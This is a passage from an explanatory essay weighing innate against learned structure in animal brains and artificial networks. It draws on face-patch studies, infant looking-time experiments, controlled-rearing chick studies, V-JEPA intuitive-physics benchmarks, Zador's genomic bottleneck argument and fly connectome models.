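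Arcaro and colleagues suggest an explanation for face selectivity that requires no innate knowledge of faces. The retinotopic map exists at birth, even in the inferotemporal cortex. Infants learn to look straight at faces because faces are rewarding. Faces therefore repeatedly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze, and plasticity makes that part selective for faces. Scenes fill the whole view, and scene patches lie in the part of the map that represents the periphery, as this explanation predicts.

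An innate face region could have existed and withered from lack of use, roughly as the orientation maps of Crair's cats did. Arcaro and colleagues counter that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that in normal monkeys they emerge only over the first five or six months. The same group documented this in *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017), which followed monkeys from the age of one month. At that age there was apparently no face patch to wither, although an innate programme that starts later and requires exposure to faces would fit the same observations.

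The evidence on whether monkeys innately prefer to look at faces is less conclusive. To avoid exposing the monkeys to faces, the researchers showed them no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, so an early preference could have faded by then. Yoichi Sugita had also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and other scientists took his results as evidence for an innate preference. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference was not statistically significant in his face-deprived monkeys.

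### Face responses in infants and blind people

*Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions* (2026) puts the first face-selective responses in the human fusiform face area at two months of age or earlier, with selectivity still increasing in childhood. The age at which researchers find these responses depends partly on the method. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) showed infants six pictures a second, every sixth one a face, and looked for brain activity that recurred once a second. Infants aged two to four months showed this activity only when the pictures were brighter, with larger objects and smoother backgrounds. A failure to find face responses in a very young brain may therefore reflect poor eyesight or unsuitable pictures, which is also a reason for caution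 about results from newborn monkeys.

Two months is long enough for an infant to have seen a great many faces, so a response to faces at that age may be learned. Even a response at birth would not prove that evolution had specified a face detector. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports that some units in a convolutional network respond selectively to faces when all the weights are still random.

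People who have been blind since birth have never seen a face. A team including N. Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher had blind people feel three-dimensional models of faces, and MIT News reported in 2020 that this activated the same region as seeing faces does in sighted people. Kanwisher said that visual input probably plays a part in sighted people, but that the region does not need it to develop in the same place with the same preference. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) had reached a similar conclusion with 14 blind people who listened to sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi trained blind adults to recognise faces from sounds that encoded pictures, and the learned faces also activated the fusiform region.

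These findings need not contradict the monkey experiment, because the two concern different kinds of deprivation. The blind participants had a lifetime of contact with people and could learn about faces by touch and hearing. Their results show that a face region can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without any experience of faces. The monkeys could see but had no faces to look at, and Arcaro and colleagues tested them only with pictures.

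Gaze cannot explain why the blind participants have a face region in the usual place, since they have never looked at a face. Something else must help to determine its location, possibly the region's connections to other parts of the brain, such as those that handle touch or social information. If those connections form before birth, they could determine where a face region develops without specifying what a face looks like, which both the monkeys and the blind participants may have had to learn.

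## Objects: infants, newborn chicks and networks trained on video

Adults expect objects to stay in one piece, to keep existing when out of sight and not to pass through each other. Spelke argues that infants share these expectations because one of their innate systems of core knowledge represents objects. This system applies a few general principles: an object's parts move together, it travels along an unbroken path, and it affects another object only by touching it. She thinks the core knowledge systems evolved long ago, so other animals should have them too.

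Infants of two and a half months already notice when something impossible happens to an object behind a screen, inside a container or under a cover. Spelke thinks they are unlikely to have seen enough of each kind of event to learn about them one by one, whereas a few general principles would cover them all. Spelke (1998) wrote that most nativists and empiricists had seen their dispute as a question for research, but had lacked the tools to study young infants. Since the 1980s, the main tool has been measuring how long infants look at things.

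### The drawbridge experiment

Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone hide under it. He concluded that for them an object out of sight no longer exists. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that such infants might know where the toy was but be unable to combine two actions to reach it, so they designed a test that required only looking.

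In their experiment, 21 infants sat in front of a screen that lay flat on a stage. The screen rose, turned through 180° like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side, and came back. The researchers repeated this until each infant's looking time had fallen by half, a procedure called habituation. They then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen hid the box, stopped against it after 120° and returned. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180°, apparently through the box. (A one-way mirror let the researchers switch to an identical stage without a box.)

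The impossible event repeated a movement that the infants had already lost interest in, so if they simply preferred new things, they should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead they looked at the impossible event for about 25 seconds on average and at the possible one for about 14. Another 22 infants, who saw the box to one side of the screen's path, showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and her co-authors concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists and that the screen cannot move through it. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) used a similar procedure and found the effect in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in those three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

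### Surprise or familiarity?

Infants do not always prefer what is new. If they have not finished taking something in, they often prefer to see it again. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that this could explain the drawbridge result. They wrote looking time as a sum:

looking time = *L* ± *S* ± *B* ± *P*

*L* is the general level of looking. *S* counts as plus if the screen moves differently from the way it moved during habituation, and as minus if it moves the same way. *B* does the same for the presence or absence of the box. *P* is plus for an impossible event and minus for a possible one. After habituation to the 180° movement without a box, the two test events give

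possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*

and the difference between them is 2*P* − 2*S*. Infants will look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (*P* is positive), but also if they merely prefer the familiar movement (*S* is negative). The 1985 experiment could not distinguish the two.

To separate them, Bogartz and his co-authors habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, then tested every infant on all three and a fourth. The infants who repeated the 1985 procedure looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and at the impossible one for 13.9, the reverse of the original result, although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, *S* and *B* predicted the average looking times to within about 1.5 seconds, and adding *P* did not improve the predictions. Infants habituated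 to the impossible event lost interest in it as fast as others did in the ordinary events. In a second experiment, infants were more likely to prefer the familiar movement if they had seen the screen move only three times rather than seven.

The researchers also reported reproducing the 1985 result in the five of twelve infants who preferred the familiar movement. This is poor evidence, because they identified those infants from their looking times in the same test trials, so the result follows almost automatically. Their failure to find any effect of *P* matters more, though an experiment with 36 infants can easily miss a modest effect.

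Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000), in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, added an objection about timing. The box was visible for two seconds in each cycle of the screen, but a cycle lasted twelve seconds in the impossible event and eight in the possible one. Infants saw the box for about four seconds in total in both events, so they may just have looked until they had seen enough of it. The control experiment could not reveal this, because the box there was always in view.

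Baillargeon replied that habituating infants to an impossible event might confuse them, that the method did not require habituation, and that many other experiments supported object permanence. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes several. In one, which used no habituation, infants of four and a half months saw a hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air, where it stayed without support. They looked longer at the floating box, but showed no such preference when the hand kept hold of the box.

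In another experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but did not appear in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared if the researchers had first shown them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. An adult would take this as a hint that one rabbit had stopped behind the screen and the other had come out. The novelty of the display does not easily explain the result, since the test events were the same with and without the hint.

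Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the familiarity objection on the method as a whole, using data from 76 studies and 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. For each study, they calculated a surprise effect and a novelty effect. The surprise effect, how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one, averaged 2.1 seconds. The novelty effect, how much longer they looked at the expected event than at the last habituation trial, averaged 1.7 seconds. If surprise were only a reaction to novelty, the same factors should have changed both effects, but they did not. Infants who had habituated more strongly showed a larger novelty effect but not a larger surprise effect, and only the surprise effect was smaller in older infants.

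This is good evidence that infants' looking reflects expectations and not only novelty. It does not settle the doubts about the drawbridge experiment, which was not among the 76 studies. Many of those studies were about the actions of agents rather than about objects. One of two statistical tests also suggested that studies that found no surprise effect had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

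Other measures have been less favourable. Pupils widen with surprise, and *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* bases the finding in its title on this response. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months in four kinds of experiment, one of them on solidity, and found no consistent reaction. Even much older children can fail when they have to act on what they know. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, dropped a toy behind a screen and let two-year-olds search for it. The children took no account of a barrier that would have stopped its fall, although children of two and a half did. Piaget's critics cannot attribute this failure to clumsiness, since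 two-year-olds are able to search. Infants' expectations may be strong enough to affect how long they look but too weak to guide their actions.

Looking times also cannot show where an expectation came from. Margoni and her co-authors accept that such findings typically reveal little about how infants acquired what they know. A five-month-old could have learned the expectation from experience, having been awake for well over 1,000 hours, most of them spent among objects that disappear behind other objects.

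### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they can't do for a baby. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and the parent is itself an object they can learn from. A chick can walk and feed itself on its first day, so it can be raised without one.

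The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and, using night-vision goggles, move them to white chambers 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. The chambers contain no solid objects, and the chicks are fed grain because a heap of grain does not keep its shape. Two of the walls are computer screens, and the object shown on them is the only one the chick has ever seen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see, as they would to their mother, and try to stay near it. To test whether a chick recognises its object, the researchers show that object on one screen and a different one on the other, while ceiling cameras record where the chick goes.

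In the experiments in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), each chick spent its first week with one virtual object that turned through a limited range of angles, and could then recognise the object from angles it had never seen. This ability is present very early, but it depends on the right kind of experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks recognised objects with coloured or shaded surfaces but not line drawings of them. Samantha Wood and Justin Wood also found in 2018 that chicks need to see an object move smoothly, so that each view leads into the next.

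Object permanence in chicks seems to be different. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara showed in 2011 that newly hatched chicks look for a hidden object behind a screen large enough to conceal it and not behind one that is too small. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood, Spelke and three colleagues raised eight chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever went behind anything else. The chicks still searched in the right place when their object was hidden. Another eight chicks saw the object go out of view thousands of times, and each time it jumped to a different location while hidden. They still searched where the object should have been.

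This is the strongest evidence for core knowledge of objects in any animal. The second group's experience contradicted permanence, and a network trained to predict the same displays would presumably have learned to expect the jumps. However, the result rests on 16 chicks, and chicks may need this knowledge at birth more than humans do because they must follow their mother within hours of hatching. The result also doesn't show how the expectation develops inside the egg, where spontaneous activity in the visual system could contribute.

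### Networks trained in the same chambers

Wood's group has also tested whether chicks recognise objects more efficiently than neural networks do. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and sent a virtual chick through it with a camera in its head. In 2021, they trained convolutional networks on its views. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey and the two Woods used vision transformers, which have less built-in structure. The virtual chick collected 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each of four conditions (two objects, each seen from two ranges of angles). The transformers learned from the timing of the images, without labels, as in the group's later work on retinal waves.

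Like the chicks, the trained transformers could tell the two objects apart from new angles. Pandey and his co-authors concluded that transformers do not need more data than newborn animals. The group also reported in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) that networks that learned from the timing of images tended to do well or badly at the same angles as the chicks.

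This seems right for the amount of visual input. At ten images a second, a chick would see 80,000 images in a little over two hours, and it had a week. But training normally repeats the same images many times, so a network may process each one far more often than a chick sees it.

The kinds of input differ more. The virtual chick walked to random places and randomly turned its head by up to 60° around each of three axes, which the researchers describe as a natural form of data augmentation. A real chick decides where to look and approaches an object it has become attached to. It also sees much finer detail, through two eyes on the sides of its head.

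The tests also differed. A chick shows what it has learned by walking towards one of two screens. A network trained in this way has no preference, so the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on top, using images of both objects with the correct labels. The result shows that the network had made the objects easy to separate, but the test relied on correct labels, which the chicks did not have. The result also does not bear on object permanence, since recognising an object from a new angle does not require any belief about where it goes when hidden.

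### Video from a child's head camera

The SAYCam data set is a partial record of what three children saw between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They wore head cameras for about two hours a week, which produced 472 hours of video. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reported the first networks trained on one child's recordings at a time. The networks were trained without labels, and a simple classifier could use the features they learned to recognise everyday categories in the child's surroundings.

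Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024). They trained several standard networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, then tested them with frozen weights, adding at most one trained layer. On average, the best network reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks also learned to locate objects roughly within a picture, although they relied more on the background than ImageNet networks did. Other networks, trained to fill in missing parts of a picture, could continue an object's outline and colour but not its finer details. Results were similar for the other two children.

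Orhan and Lake name two biases that their networks did have, which are building complex features from simple ones and treating a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Neither is specific to objects, agents or places, so the experiment counts against the claim that a learner needs such specific biases to form visual categories from what a child sees. The comparison with ImageNet is harder to interpret, because photographers usually centred the object in ImageNet's pictures, and the tests largely used similar photographs.

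Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, asked whether a network could also learn what words refer to. This is a classic problem for empiricists, because a child who hears "ball" might connect it with the ball, its colour, the floor or the act of throwing. Some psychologists have proposed that children have special biases that narrow the options, such as assuming that a new word names a whole object. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child, about 1% of the child's waking time, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. The video contained about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

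Their model has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists gives a score *s*. For a given frame, the probability that the model assigns to the utterance spoken at that moment is

*p* = *e*^(*s* of the right utterance) / sum of *e*^*s* over all the utterances in the batch

and training adjusts the weights to raise it. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and three utterances score 2 ("throw the ball"), 1 ("where's the cat?") and 0 ("all done"). The probability of the right one is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.67. Raising it moves "throw the ball" closer to this frame. Over many frames the floor and the toys nearby change while the ball remains, so the word "ball" ends up close to pictures of balls.

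In the test, the model received a word and four frames from the child's video, and had to choose the frame that showed what the word named. It was right 61.6% of the time over 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained with the frames and utterances randomly re-paired did hardly better than guessing. CLIP, a model of similar design trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%.

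The model did much worse on pictures of objects against a white background, scoring 34.7% over 64 categories. Mao, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that it struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes. Two-year-olds easily recognise such objects in a picture book. The model also received words that were already separated and written down, so it didn't have to find them in a stream of speech. The test covered only words for visible things, so it is no evidence about verbs, or words like "more". Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that current models could generalise from much less input than they usually get. The experiment supports his claim for common nouns, and it shows that a learner can begin to acquire them without a built-in assumption about whole objects.

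### PLATO's built-in objects

These networks learned to recognise and name objects, which does not require knowing how objects behave. Researchers have tested networks for this knowledge with the method used on infants. They show a network a possible and an impossible version of the same event and measure its "surprise", the difference between what it predicted and what came next. The network passes if the impossible version produces more surprise.

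In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used this test in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. Their model, PLATO, divides each video frame into objects before it learns anything about physics. One network compresses each object's appearance into a short code. The program tracks which code belongs to which object from frame to frame, and a second network learns to predict the codes in the next frame.

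PLATO trained on simulated videos of simple shapes rolling, falling and colliding, with no impossible events. When tested, it made larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones in all five categories, which included objects vanishing behind a screen, passing through each other and changing shape. As little as 28 hours of video was enough to produce this effect. Networks trained on the same videos, but not divided into objects, learned far less, and Piloto and colleagues concluded that learning depended critically on representing objects.

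PLATO supports Spelke's view that the division of a scene into objects is innate, but undermines her view that knowledge about objects is innate too. The researchers built in the division, a representational format (*r*) in Marcus's terms, but not the knowledge (*k*) that objects are solid and continue to exist, which PLATO learned from a very modest amount of video. However, the simulator supplied error-free information about which pixels belonged to which object. An infant has no such source, so an innate system for objects would have to work this out itself, and PLATO shows what such a system would be useful for but not how it could work.

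### V-JEPA and the same test without objects

Meta's V-JEPA has no division into objects. It is a vision transformer that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, but it does not predict the missing pixels. According to Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, training minimises

‖*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f*′(hidden part)‖

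where *f* is a network that turns video into lists of numbers, *p* is a network that predicts the lists for the hidden part, and the bars add up the sizes of the differences. The target network *f*′ is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of *f*. The system can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves, and concentrate on what is predictable.

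With no further training, the largest V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from a test called IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%. A model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were all close to chance. The researchers also tested 20 networks with random weights, in case the videos contained clues that had nothing to do with physics. The table shows some of the results for a smaller V-JEPA, averaged over five training runs:

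| Property (test) | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence (GRASP) | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Object permanence (InfLevel) | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Shape stays the same (IntPhys) | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Inertia (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The controls were worthwhile because untrained networks scored 58.4% on support. For each property, Garrido and colleagues let the model use whichever number of past frames gave the best score. They did the same for every other system, so the comparisons are fair, but the scores are somewhat inflated.

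V-JEPA was no better than the untrained networks on solidity or collisions. An infant must understand solidity to be surprised by the drawbridge, because the event is odd only if the screen should have hit the hidden box. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

The full training set for this version was about 15 years of instructional videos from the internet. Cutting it to 128 hours, much less than a five-month-old has seen, made little difference, and accuracy on IntPhys stayed above 70% for every property. But the researchers kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The content of the videos mattered more than the quantity, and training only on short clips of hands moving things left the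 model almost at chance.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. This is true of machines, for the properties on which V-JEPA succeeded. V-JEPA also learned object permanence without a division into objects, which PLATO's results had suggested was necessary. The networks that had failed without one may have lacked a good training objective. V-JEPA cannot refute Spelke's claim, which is about where the expectations of infants and other animals come from. The chicks that had never seen an object hidden could not have learned permanence as V-JEPA did, from examples of hidden objects.

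### Harder videos and a child's view

A later benchmark made V-JEPA's success look narrower. IntPhys2, which Meta researchers published in June 2025, has more realistic scenes with changing light and shadows, and in some videos the camera moves. People got 96.44% right. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested four models on it in December 2025, including a V-JEPA that they had trained on the SAYCam recordings:

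| Model | Training video | IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |

All four scored at or just above chance. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 3,600 times as much video as the model trained on SAYCam but did not do meaningfully better. When Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame, the curves for the possible and impossible versions of an event were nearly the same, so small random differences could decide which version a model rejected. One likely reason for the drop from 98% is limited memory, since the original V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

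Su and colleagues infer that neither the amount of video nor its source limits these models. The evidence about amount is good. The evidence about source is weaker, because a test that every model fails cannot show whether one kind of training video is better than another. An easier test, such as the original IntPhys, would better show the value of video from a child's viewpoint.

The SAYCam model is not a fair stand-in for an infant. Its 472 hours of video come from three children and are far less than any one of them saw. The cameras also did not record what the children were doing. A child who pushes a cup off a table knows they caused the fall, whereas the network receives only a video of a cup falling. Su and colleagues suggest adding information about movement. BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera video, records this with motion sensors.

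## What a genome can specify: innate structure as the product of evolution

The chicks that searched for a hidden object had never seen one hidden, so they must have inherited either the expectation itself or something that produces it before hatching. A genome can specify only a limited amount of such structure, because it holds far less information than a full description of a large brain's wiring would need. This mismatch is central to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's argument about what animals inherit and how engineers should design networks.

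### Zador's argument

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) starts from how little time young animals have to learn. One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to collect that many. Zador doubts that children make up the difference mainly through a powerful way of learning without labels, as many AI researchers conclude, because many animals have far less time than children. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

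He concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the wiring present at birth also allows animals to learn quickly. Natural selection favours innate ability. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another starts at 50% and takes a month to reach 98%, more of the first species will survive the month. Learning helps when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

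Zador supports "most" with striking examples rather than a count. The claim is plausible for insects, but he calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. He also cites monkeys' preference for faces they had never seen as evidence of an innate mechanism, but the later experiments on monkeys raised without faces cast doubt on it.

### The genome calculation

DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, or 6.4 billion bits, which is 800 megabytes. To list the brain's wiring, one would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, and there are about 10¹⁴ synapses. The table compares this with the worm *C. elegans*:

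| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | 9 | 37 |
| Bits for the whole list | 63,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | 2 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁹ |

The worm's list would fit into its genome about 3,000 times. The human list is about 580,000 times too long for the human genome, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" Zador gives.

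A large brain's genome therefore can't list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Another rule might connect neurons that have one molecule on their surface to neurons that have a different one. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it is useful, because rules too compact to record every detail have to capture what is generally important. He argues that evolution could have given us a larger genome, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but this is weak evidence because most of the extra DNA in such genomes consists of repeated sequences.

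### What the numbers leave open

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the mismatch between the size of the genome and the number of connections in a nervous system. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) infers that heredity cannot pre-wire a fully specified nervous system, and predicts that animals under tighter genomic constraints will rely more on learning. But one sentence can fully specify a regular grid of connections, however large. The mismatch rules out only wiring in which most connections are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them does not help to predict the others.

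In his 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind*, Marcus treated the genome as a compressed set of building instructions, so that a small number of genes is no obstacle to a complex innate mind. He notes that over 90% of our genes are active in the development of the brain, and that processes such as cell migration and the guidance of growing nerve fibres produce "a rich first draft" of the brain before experience. He also cites a 2000 experiment in which the brain's basic structure formed even without synaptic transmission, the main route by which experience reaches the brain.

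The size of the human genome gives no reason to think that innate structure is limited to a few small biases. The transformer that played grandmaster-level chess without search had 270 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 4.3 billion bits, which would fit in the genome if it stored nothing else. Most of the genome is not available for specifying innate structure, and cells have no known way of reading a list of weights from it. But even one per cent of it is eight megabytes, about as much text as eight long novels.

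Neither argument shows what evolution put in the genome. The genome could hold a few rules for building a uniform cortex that learns everything else, or detailed instructions for core knowledge of objects. The calculation doesn't even rule out Elman's strongest kind of innateness, in which genes fix the detailed connections of the cortex, as long as those connections follow a pattern.

### Networks that grow from a smaller network

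Zador and three colleagues then tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works without further training. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real neurons. The genomic network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The aim is to minimise

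*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γ* *H*(*G*)

where *E*₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome *G*, and *γ* sets how much size matters. In practice the researchers chose a size and minimised the error.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and one of the genomic networks had 1,973. The researchers trained the large network on 10,000 images, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and replaced the large network's weights with this approximate copy. They repeated the cycle 500 times. The accuracies were:

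| Task | Compression | Before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights reduced the initial accuracy on digits to chance (10%), so the network depended on having the right weights in the right places. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

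These results show that a network can inherit a specific skill through a narrow bottleneck. They give less support to Zador's idea that inherited wiring makes learning faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks that started with random weights. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than a random one. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better, with the generated weights helping as much as a direct copy of the trained weights, which contained 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the lowest layers, the generated weights helped more than the copy.

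Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to move. Without it, the cheetah often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. This is the study's best evidence that a bottleneck favours general solutions, although the compression was very mild.

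The designers supplied some of the structure. They kept the convolutional layers of the network for photographs. In the network for digits, they labelled each input neuron with a code for its pixel's row and column, so the genomic network could easily give neighbouring pixels similar weights. The method also passes what the large network has learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the net effect resembles ordinary evolution.

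The compression is also far short of the 580,000-fold that the human brain would require. But the smallest usable genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may be easier to compress. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the method in which the genome specifies a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, which better reflects the randomness of real development. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that recurrent networks (networks with loops) with generated weights performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks.

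### Wiring that works with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha asked in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019) how much a network's wiring diagram can do by itself. Their program started with very sparse networks and changed them at random by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing the function that a unit computes. It gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested the network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2, and bred from the networks that had few connections and did well on average across those values.

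The tasks were to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, to walk on two legs and to drive a racing car. The table shows the average rewards, with a conventional design for comparison:

| Task | Design | Every weight random | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole | Conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
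| Walking | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Conventional | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | Conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With a shared weight, the evolved networks could balance the pole after a few swings. They could also drive, though they cut corners. They failed when every connection had its own random weight. A path of two connections shows why sharing matters. If both weights are 1.5 or both are −1.5, the signal is multiplied by 2.25 and keeps its sign. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, the sign flips, and a command to push the cart left becomes a command to push it right. Gaier and Ha had tried separate random weights first and thought they had succeeded, until they found that a bug had given every connection the same value.

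An evolved network classified 82% of handwritten digits correctly on average when all its connections shared one random weight, and 92% with the best shared weight. The 92% matches a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights, but a small convolutional network gets over 99%.

These networks had no trained weights, but their abilities still came from data. For the digits, the program bred 960 networks at a time for 4,096 generations and used the training images to choose among them. The driving network also received its view of the road from a separate, trained network. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that leaves a large network's random weights unchanged and learns only which connections to keep. The remaining network performs well. A system can therefore store what it learns in its wiring as well as in its weights.

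### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

In real animals, researchers can now map the wiring and ask how much it reveals. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the measured connections of 64 types of neuron that help a fruit fly to see motion. (A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system or part of one.)

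The fly's eye consists of hundreds of small units, each with its own column of neurons behind it. The researchers assumed that the wiring is the same in every column. Convolution relies on the same assumption, and this kind of repetition lets a short set of rules specify a large circuit. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 numbers remained unknown, such as how fast each type of neuron responds. Gradient descent adjusted these numbers until the network could estimate motion in video clips. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity to build the network.

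They trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and the networks' median prediction of which change a cell type prefers was right for all 32 types for which the answer was known. The networks also identified T4 and T5 cells as the fly's motion detectors.

Both the wiring and the training mattered. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the response to brightness well and the response to motion badly. Networks built only from which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells, did poorly even after training. The measurements did not rule out every wrong solution. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion, but the 50 networks fell into three groups, in which it preferred upward motion, downward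 motion or neither. The correct group was best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 and 5.357.

The study shows that a wiring diagram reveals a great deal about what a circuit does. It can't show how much of that wiring is innate, because a connectome does not record how each connection arose. Gradient descent in the model may correspond to the evolution that gave each cell type its properties, rather than to anything a fly does during its life.

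In October 2024, Seung's *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* used the fly's wiring, without any training, to predict that six other cell types help the fly see shapes by encoding the orientation of what it sees, much as Hubel and Wiesel's neurons do in cats. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled activity across the fly's brain and found that it splits into small, largely independent circuits. Experimenters still have to test this result by stimulating neurons and measuring which others respond.

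### How learning can guide evolution

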